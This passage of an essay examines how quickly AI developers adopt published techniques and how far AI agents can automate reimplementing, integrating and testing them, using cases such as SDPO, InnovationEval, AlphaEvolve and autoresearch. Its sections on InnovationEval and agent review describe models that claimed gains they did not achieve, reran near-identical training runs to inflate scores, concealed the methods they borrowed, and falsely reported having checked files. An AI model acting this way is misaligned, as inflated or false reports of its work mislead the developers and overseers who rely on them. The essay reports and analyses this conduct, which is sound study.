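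The essay draws on Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a study that Josephson co-wrote. It calls an advance compute-independent if it helps by a similar amount at low and high compute. A compute-dependent advance does little good, or even harm, at low compute and helps a great deal at high compute. The team trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without several techniques and calculated each one's compute multiplier. Josephson gives the model's size as about 165 million parameters and reports a combined gain of 3.5 times from three compute-independent techniques, with no training gain from multi-query attention. The paper reports two models, of about 50 and 110 million parameters:

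| Technique | Multiplier, 50 million | Multiplier, 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the distance between tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The 3.5-fold gain fell by almost half in a model about twice as large, even though the techniques are supposed to help equally at every size. The multi-query figure for the larger model is also doubtful. That model reached a slightly lower error than the baseline (3.535 against 3.542), so its multiplier should be at least 1 by the study's own definition. Both models are tiny, and the team stopped training after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model would need about 600,000 to converge.

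A more basic problem is that the experiment measured training, whereas multi-query attention saves time and memory when a model generates text. A reader who commented on Josephson's essay made this point and added that anyone could have calculated the saving at large scale from first principles. The cache formula supports this, and Shazeer had already measured a twelvefold gain in a small model. Multi-query attention is therefore a poor example of an advance that needs large experiments. The transformer is a better example because its advantage over an older design grew with training compute in the experiment that Epoch AI reports.

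Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects to the wider conclusion. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at the leading companies may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is small compared with a frontier run but far more than most researchers can afford, and it may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent advance. Both accept that researchers can find important techniques without a full-size run, but they disagree about how much compute the smaller experiments need.

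### What automated researchers could have done

Rechecking old ideas would have shortened this delay more than reading every paper, which would have saved little time because the relevant developers already knew of the method. An automated researcher could keep a list of rejected techniques, record why each one wasn't worth using, and recalculate its benefit, which takes seconds for multi-query attention, whenever a company plans longer contexts or expects more users.

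Automated researchers might also have found the grouped version sooner. Shazeer compared one shared set of keys and values with designs that had fewer or narrower heads, but did not try two or four shared sets. Google published that intermediate option three and a half years later. At two hours per model, automated researchers could have tried it within a day. They might not have recognised its value, though, because sharing one set reduced the quality of Shazeer's small model so slightly that there was little loss to recover.

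Rechecking thousands of old ideas would take a lot of compute unless the agents could predict which ones were worth testing. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and built a system to predict which idea had won on more benchmarks. The system combined a search tool for earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs. It chose correctly in 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs. Without fine-tuning, leading models did no better than chance.

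The team also recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave them 45 of the pairs, with five experts judging each one. The experts' majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time and the system 64.4 per cent. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60 per cent, or 27 correct pairs against the system's 29. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that the skill carries over to unpublished ideas.

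Later systems need less special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to small machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. But its predictions explained only about half the variation in the results, and all five models underestimated large effects.

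Choosing a series of experiments is a harder test, because each choice depends on earlier results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at directing experiments on eight research tasks, with the same AI agent writing all the code. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Each task used a single H100 and had a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, an earlier model's efficiency fell by about half.

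A model can also save compute by predicting an experiment's outcome from its early results. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs. The best models predicted smooth error curves well, and records of related runs reduced their prediction errors by 39 per cent. No method reliably identified the runs that would fail. These studies also don't establish whether a model can foresee that an idea with little value today will become valuable when people use AI differently, the prediction that multi-query attention required.

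### Would a flood of papers lengthen the search?

AI systems can both read and write papers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) describe filtering hundreds of AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck. They trained a small model that picked the better of two ideas 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. Such a model would help, but when good ideas are rare, even a good filter lets through many bad ones.

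Suppose that 1,000 papers a month propose new techniques and that 10 of these would improve a particular model. A filter that judges 82 per cent of papers correctly keeps about 8 of the good ones and 178 of the others, so the developer runs about 23 tests for each success. If AI authors produce ten times as many papers with the same share of good ones, each success still takes about 23 tests. If all the added papers are bad, each success takes about 220 tests. The 82 per cent figure is probably too high for real papers, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of their ideas to make the program worse, which real papers rarely propose.

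The share of good ideas might not fall far. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose 415 experiments based on recent papers, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The experiments the models ranked highest were not clearly better than the ones they had written down first, so a developer would have to do its own filtering and then test whatever remained. Automated readers could keep up with almost any number of papers, but the extra tests would use compute and could make small-scale validation take longer.

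## Self-distillation policy optimization: can AI agents rebuild a published method?

Once a developer has picked a paper, someone has to turn it into working code. AI agents are already good programmers, so reimplementation looks like the easiest of the six delays to automate. In October 2026 Epoch AI published InnovationEval, a test in which agents try to improve the post-training of a language model. Epoch AI compares their gains with those of a recent human method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Some agents had never seen SDPO. Others had memorised the method or were given the paper, but still fell short of the published result.

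### How SDPO works

SDPO addresses a weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model attempts each question several times. Each attempt earns a reward, such as 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward

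Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each token of a passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each token of a failing one gets −0.25, even if only one character of the failing program was wrong. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

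Test software often returns more than a pass or a fail. It might report a division by zero on line 73, along with the input that caused it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages in four steps:

1. The model, acting as the student, answers a question.
2. The training software collects feedback on the answer. This can be an error message, or a correct solution if another attempt at the same question succeeded.
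3. The software puts the question and the feedback into a new prompt. The same model, now acting as the teacher, calculates how likely each token of the original answer would be. It does not write a new answer.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the student, which sees no feedback, gives probabilities closer to the teacher's.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a function that lists the numbers up to n. It writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer with that feedback, its probabilities change mainly around the mistake. SDPO turns these changes into a separate advantage for each possible token:

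advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student had given "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher 0.1, the token's advantage would be log(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about −2.2. When both give a token the same probability, its advantage is zero.

Written out in full, the quantity that training reduces is:

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ stopgrad π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

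π is the model, x the question, f the feedback and y₍<t₎ the part of the answer before token t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Stopgrad holds the teacher's probabilities fixed. Without it, training could also close the gap by moving the teacher towards the student, and the model would learn to ignore the feedback.

Two further changes make training more stable. The teacher's parameters follow the student's slowly, or stay partly tied to the original model's, and a symmetric measure of distance replaces KL. To save memory, the software compares only the most likely tokens at each position individually, for example the top 100, and treats the rest as one group.

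### The gain that a copy has to match

SDPO did best on programming problems with detailed error messages. An eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, solved 48.8 per cent of them after SDPO training and 41.2 per cent after GRPO. It also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt at the same question, the average rose from 66.6 to 70.2 per cent. The gain varied widely between tasks, as the best scores within five hours of training show:

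| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO lost three of the ten comparisons, and about seven-tenths of the total gain came from Olmo's chemistry score. An engineer who rebuilt SDPO perfectly but tried it first on biology could easily have decided that the method was useless or the code was broken. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage on the programming problems grew with model size, so a cautious developer who started with a very small model might have missed it.

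### Trying to invent something as good

In the main part of InnovationEval, Epoch AI tested two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had to devise a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). One of Hübotter's science runs took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours. At that rate, the agents had enough compute for roughly 125 runs, which left plenty of room to experiment.

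Epoch AI scored each technique by its share of SDPO's gain:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the full gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15 per cent. If the full gain were the 7.6 points of the programming test above, 15 per cent would be about 1.1 points. Sol also seems to have achieved this by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance, though Fable 5 claimed a gain in its write-up.

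This is a weak result for automated invention, but a developer that wants to adopt SDPO doesn't need to invent it.

### Models that knew the method

Epoch AI's follow-up is closer to adoption. Two newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and both showed signs of having memorised details of SDPO.

GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any model, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change improved its score only a little. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of the three models matched SDPO's published result.

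Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. Fable 5.1's abandoned attempt is the most useful case because it is the mistake a busy research team would most like to avoid. A bad result from new training code has several possible causes, including a bug, poor settings and an unlucky choice of task. SDPO can also go wrong without producing an error message. If a programmer forgets the stopgrad, the program runs and the loss falls, but the model may be learning to ignore feedback. If the teacher changes too quickly, training may look fine for a while and then become unstable.

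An experienced engineer would look for such faults before starting a long run. SDPO can work only if the teacher, which sees the feedback, judges answers better than the student does. Checking this on a few hundred questions takes far less computing than training the model. A failed check would suggest a problem with the prompt or the feedback rather than with the whole method.

The follow-up probably understates how well agents can reimplement a paper when that is all they have to do. The task called for a new technique, so a model that recognised SDPO had a reason to alter or disguise it, whereas a developer would ask for a faithful copy. The published score is also hard to match, because Hübotter and colleagues had searched for good settings. With only one method and so few attempts, a single abandoned run has a large effect on the result.

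Outside the test, nobody had to rebuild SDPO from its description, because its code is public. Human researchers needed only about three months to notice the method, get it running, modify it and write up the results. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (April 2026) describes a system that trains on successful attempts with GRPO and on failed ones with SDPO. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (May 2026) also builds on SDPO, and *MulFeRL* (2026) compares a rival technique against it.

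### Inflated results and the cost of checking

When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress in the main test, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckier results. A run's score depends partly on chance, such as which answers the model generates. If chance moves scores by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, even though the method is no better. This 1.5-point difference is larger than Sol's real gain would be in the 7.6-point example.

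Both models noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Both models also described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

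A developer that receives such a report has to check it, which takes chips and people's time. With the same one-point noise, showing that a one-point gain is real takes about eight runs each of the new and old methods. At 24 GPU-hours per run, that is 384 GPU-hours, or about an eighth of an InnovationEval budget. The runs can happen in parallel, so the check might still take only six hours. A four-point gain would be fairly clear from one or two runs of each method. Researchers can do many more runs when each takes very little compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, about a contest to train a small image classifier, reports scores based on 200 runs of each solution.

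People's time may be harder to find. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team then spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs, which is more than a working week per paper. A company checking one reimplementation wouldn't need to be so thorough, but its staff could easily spend longer checking the code than the agent spent writing it.

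Having another agent check the work helps only if that agent actually checks it. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent failed to open some of the files, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with these false reports as in runs where they covered every file. Splitting the work among several agents improved coverage but did not make the reports honest.

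This problem may shrink quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can also reduce cheating by fixing the number of runs in advance and measuring the final score on questions the agent cannot see.

### Three easier tests

Agents have done much better on less demanding tests. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code behind a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. It must install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that the best system scored about 21.5 per cent on the hardest tasks when the benchmark came out in September 2024. Fifteen months later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5 per cent, and one of the benchmark's creators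 declared it solved.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is harder because agents have to rebuild 20 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. An AI judge marks their work against 8,316 requirements that OpenAI drew up with the papers' authors. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 per cent. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41 per cent after 48 hours. The agents earned most of their marks for writing code and very few for matching the papers' results.

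Those scores come from models that are now several generations old. The study of unpublished papers found that by the summer of 2026, agents were completing all the engineering for a research paper on their own. That is a large advance on the coding side of PaperBench, but weaker evidence of progress on the results side, since the same agents still reached poor conclusions.

In June 2025, researchers at Meta published the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, which is built from successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent starts with one record-holding program and tries to reproduce the improvement behind the next record, sometimes with hints that range from an outline of the code to a short paper explaining the change. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers. Early agents recovered less than a fifth without hints, and even the best recovered less than half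 with them.

The most comparable 2026 result comes from the optimizer version of the speedrun. Prime Intellect started its agents at 3,290 training steps, against a human record of 2,600. Without internet access, Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap. The agents could choose their own improvements, so the task differed from rebuilding a specified method. But none of them found a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled published ones. Fable 5 was in effect recalling, coding and combining known techniques, which is most of what reimplementation involves.

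The same model probably did so well there and so badly on InnovationEval partly because the speedrun gives a quick, clear score, so an agent can try a change, see that it failed and try again many times a day. People have also discussed the speedrun publicly for years. Post-training gives slower and noisier feedback. Clark reports that the best agents on PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small open models, scored 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026, while the versions fine-tuned by the models' own developers scored 51 per cent.

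### Running, rebuilding and matching

These tests measure different achievements. An agent that runs supplied code starts with a working program and can check its output against the paper. An agent that rebuilds a method has to fill in whatever the paper leaves out. To match the full gain, it also has to find good settings, notice bugs that don't produce errors, and train long enough to tell a real improvement from luck.

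An agent could earn high partial marks on a checklist like PaperBench's and still fail to reproduce SDPO. Suppose a method depends on ten details and an agent gets each one right 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A marker who checks the details separately would give it 93 per cent on average. But the agent would get all ten right in fewer than half of its attempts, and one wrong detail can remove the entire benefit.

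### How much of the delay is left

When a technique is released with working code, reimplementation now causes almost no delay. The hypothetical 52-week lag in the first section included four weeks for reimplementation, but an agent can probably get released code running in a day or two, most of it machine time. Agents save less time than this comparison suggests, because people could already download and run Muon or SDPO. Most of the remaining work is fitting the code into the developer's own training system.

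For techniques released without code, AI has removed much of the time spent writing the first version. The sparse-attention code that took one of Owen's interviewees a month might now take an agent hours to draft. Getting from the draft to a faithful copy takes longer. If an agent needs twenty rounds of debugging, each with a six-hour training run, the runs alone take five days. Quicker checks between runs would reduce that, while a method that shows its benefit only in larger models would need more time. A reasonable guess is that agents could cut the time for something like SDPO from four weeks to one or two, including some human checking.

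That guess assumes the agent eventually succeeds. If it gives up, as Fable 5.1 did, and reports that the method doesn't work, the developer may drop a good technique for months or permanently. Having several agents rebuild the method separately would reduce this risk, though copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

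## AlphaEvolve at Google: fitting faster code into a production system

After engineers reproduce a method, they still have to integrate it into their company's training system. Google has given some of this work to AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1 per cent. It also took only days to do a tuning job that used to take engineers weeks or months.

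### What a technique has to fit

The lowest level consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A new kind of network layer often has no fast kernel, so someone has to write one. And if the new layer writes its numbers to memory in a different order from the one a kernel requires, the chip has to rearrange them first, which can take more time than the layer saves.

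Engineers also decide which chip holds which numbers and when the chips exchange them, as Moonshot had to do for Muon. They must also account for rounding, which can make two mathematically equivalent programs produce different results on a chip. Training systems store many numbers in 16 bits or fewer, and bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only about eight binary digits. In that format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 a hundred times gives 256, while adding the hundred ones together first gives the correct 356.

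A long training run also needs checkpoints so that it can restart after a crash. If a new optimizer keeps extra running totals, the checkpoints have to include them, and the software must be able to reload them onto a different number of chips. Finally, the system that generates text for users has its own code and often its own type of chip, so engineers may have to do much of the work twice.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

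Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and scores it. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a program from a database of earlier versions, plus a few others as inspiration.
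2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, along with any background the engineer has provided.
3. A language model proposes changes, usually by replacing particular blocks of code. The original system used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones only if the program does well.
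5. The program and its scores go into the database.

AlphaEvolve uses two older methods to keep its programs varied, because a search that always built on the top scorer would soon produce only variations on one idea. Island models evolve groups of programs separately. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) also describes both methods. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolution and repeatedly asked the model to improve the original program, results on two mathematical tasks got worse.

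FunSearch, an earlier Google system, needed millions of samples from a language model to improve a function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can rewrite hundreds of lines. Because there are far fewer candidates to test, Google can use around 100 hours of computing on each one.

### One day in a hundred

Google trains Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. The matrices are too large for the small, fast memory beside a chip's processor, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies those. For two square matrices of width n and square tiles of width t, the kernel has to load roughly this many numbers:

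numbers loaded = 2n³ ÷ t

If n is 4,096, tiles of width 128 require about 1.07 billion loads and tiles of width 256 require half as many. But holding three of the larger tiles in fast memory, at two bytes per number, takes 393 KB, compared with 98 KB for the smaller ones. Larger tiles can also fit the matrix badly. A matrix 4,100 numbers wide needs a seventeenth column of 256-wide tiles, and that column is almost empty.

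Engineers can find the best tile size by trial and error, but they have to repeat the search whenever the matrices change shape. The alternative is a heuristic, a rule that picks a good size for any shape. Writing one by hand takes detailed knowledge of the kernel, the chip and the compiler, which translates code into the chip's instructions.

Novikov and colleagues gave this job to AlphaEvolve. They collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, using half for the search and the other half to test the result. They scored each candidate by its running time on real TPUs. Because the heuristic controls only how the kernel divides up the multiplication, a bad candidate could slow the kernel down but could not make it carry out the wrong operation.

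The winning heuristic made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' heuristic had, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of training time, since running 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by about a fifth, or 1 per cent of the total. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved only about 5 per cent.

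A 1 per cent saving shortens a 100-day run by one day. If the run costs $100 million, the saving is worth about $1 million. Ten separate savings of this size would shorten the run by nine to ten days.

The fall in engineering time matters more for the adoption lag. Novikov and colleagues report that kernel tuning used to take several months of dedicated effort, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it took weeks. Both say it now takes days. The disagreement suggests that these are rough recollections, but even going from weeks to days is a large saving. If tuning took eight weeks and now takes one, a technique delayed only by its kernel is ready seven weeks sooner.

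However, Google's kernel already worked. With a new technique, someone first has to write a slow but correct version for AlphaEvolve to speed up and for the evaluator to use as a comparison. But a change that affects only speed can skip some of the usual delays, because a developer could install it the next time a run restarts from a checkpoint, without waiting for a new run.

Another project needed more checking because a bad edit could change a model's output. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code that a compiler had produced for FlashAttention, in a model that Google serves to users on GPUs. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The attention kernel became 32 per cent faster and the code around it 15 per cent faster.

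Faster kernels let engineering work substitute for extra chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute in AI research overall, using staff numbers, wages and chip prices at four companies. Labour replaced compute easily in one model but hardly at all in the other, which was based on how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The study can't show which model is right because it has only 27 yearly observations and several of its inputs are guesses.

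### Results since 2025

A year after the announcement, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system had also found better rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's large database, it cut the extra data written to storage by 20 per cent. It also suggested compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9 per cent less space.

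Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the payments company Klarna used it to double the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna's gain is far larger than Gemini's 1 per cent, probably in part because Google's specialists had left less to improve. Google chose these examples to promote a product, so they are weak evidence of how often the system fails.

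Other groups are building similar tools. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites several, including an NVIDIA experiment from February 2025 that used the DeepSeek-R1 model to write kernels.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said a major reason for the company's faster releases was AI systems that help to design, train and debug their successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is an executive's judgement, and it doesn't separate the effect of integration work from other causes.

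### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that lines of code differ greatly in value. Adding the missing stopgrad to a faulty copy of SDPO changes one line but can make the whole method work, which may be worth more than thousands of lines of dashboard code. Easier coding also encourages people to take on less important jobs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have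 needed four years. But Anthropic describes this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it did not bring any other project forward by four years.

A speed test that Anthropic repeats with every new model is more informative because the task stays the same. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

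These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic cautions against reading them as speed-ups of real training. AlphaEvolve sped up a single kernel 1.23-fold at Google, where experts had already tuned the code. The human figure also doesn't measure how far a person could get in a week. Still, the rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is strong evidence that models have become much better at this kind of work.

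### Where quick tests run out

The test in both cases is quick and exact. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues that performance work suits AI for this reason. To check a faster program, engineers run it on typical work and time it against the old one. Its follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), adds that such changes usually preserve the system's correctness, or that correctness is easy to check.

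Some faults appear only after days of training, like the growing weights that Moonshot found with the original Muon. Slow tests greatly delay an evolutionary search because each improvement builds on earlier ones. One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical programs took 15 rounds of changes. Testing 15 successive rounds would take two and a half hours with a ten-minute test, but 150 days with a ten-day test, however many chips the developer has.

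Simulators can sometimes replace the slow test. Google used one to evolve a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, then checked the rule on recent workloads it had held back. After Google installed it everywhere, the rule recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, as the simulator had predicted. But according to *Barbarians at the Gate*, building simulators that model complex systems accurately with little computation is an unsolved problem.

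Faults that involve thousands of chips are also hard to test because confirming a fix can take a long time. Suppose a bug crashes a run once in every thousand steps, on average. To be 95 per cent sure that a fix has worked, engineers need about 3,000 steps without a crash. At ten seconds a step, that takes more than eight hours, and if the bug appears only on the full cluster, they need the full cluster throughout. Trying twenty fixes in turn would take about a week. Even on smaller systems, testing can be slow because there are many conditions to cover. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), which is about AI-designed data systems, reports that testing different workloads and failures can make one round take hours and a whole project take weeks.

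AI agents can still save a lot of time when a fault is easy to reproduce. After a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Better system design can also limit the disruption faults cause. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo training method divides a run among separate "islands" of chips, so a hardware failure in one does not stop the others.

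A change that alters what the model learns is harder still, because the old program's output is no longer the right answer. A faster attention kernel should match the original's output to within rounding error, but a new form of attention is supposed to produce different output. Comparing the two outputs would therefore reject good designs along with bad ones. An evaluator can still catch crashes and check the new code against a slow reference version of the same design, but finding out whether the model learns better takes training runs.

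### Who reads the code?

People still check much of what the agents write. If engineers once spent a tenth of their time reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would take four-fifths of their time. In response, Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. The company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. That helps, but people or other tools would still need to find the rest, and a bug in training code may be harder to notice than one that takes down a website.

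AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres is easy to review because it is a formula of a few lines. Google preferred it to a neural network trained for the same job partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. A rewritten training pipeline with hundreds of changed lines takes much longer to review. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains, an AlphaEvolve customer, told Google that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

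The hypothetical technique in the first section needed eight weeks of integration engineering. Suppose writing and tuning code took five of those weeks, test runs across the cluster took two, and review took one. Making the writing and tuning ten times faster would cut the total to three and a half weeks. If the extra code doubled the review time, the total would be four and a half weeks.

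## Autoresearch: running small tests by the hundred

Once a new technique runs in a developer's system, the developer must test whether it improves the model. The first tests use small models, which train quickly and give a clear score, so AI agents can run the tests with little help. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch, a program that lets an agent run such tests all night. Agents have found real improvements this way, but they have also wasted many runs and mistaken lucky results for progress.

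### A test every five minutes

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, divides the work among three files. One prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model, the optimizer and the training code, all of which the agent may rewrite. The last is a page of instructions in plain English, written by a person. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training code.
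2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one chip.
3. It measures the model's error on unseen text.
4. It keeps the edit if the error fell and discards it otherwise.

This allows about 12 tests an hour, or 100 a night. The program measures error in bits per byte of text instead of per token, so scores stay comparable even if the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (gu-log, *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?*, 2026). That averages about 0.6 per cent per change, but the 11 per cent is for the whole set, so a few of the 20 may do nothing.

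Doubling the number of layers is also a small step compared with the jump to a frontier model. Five-minute runs favour changes that improve results within five minutes. Weight decay, which Muon needed only in longer runs, might well fail such a test. Karpathy's answer is to have many agents tune small models and then move the best ideas to larger and larger ones. He told his followers that all the leading labs would do this.

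Critics replied that autoresearch was mostly a new version of AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good designs and settings. Karpathy objected that the older methods could not write arbitrary code or read about other people's work. The critics have a point when the job is only to tune settings. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), classical search methods consistently beat AI agents at tuning a fixed list of settings in Karpathy's program. The agents had trouble keeping track of earlier trials. Letting them edit the code narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hybrid of a classical method and a language model did best. A developer adopting a new kind of layer could have an agent write the layer and a classical search tune it.

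### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Amazon tried the same loop on two systems that help it recommend books. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks. One system places books near each other if customers tend to buy them together, and each test of it took 9 to 19 hours on several chips. The other sorts books into nested groups, and its tests took 6 to 52 minutes on one chip and cost about 760 times less.

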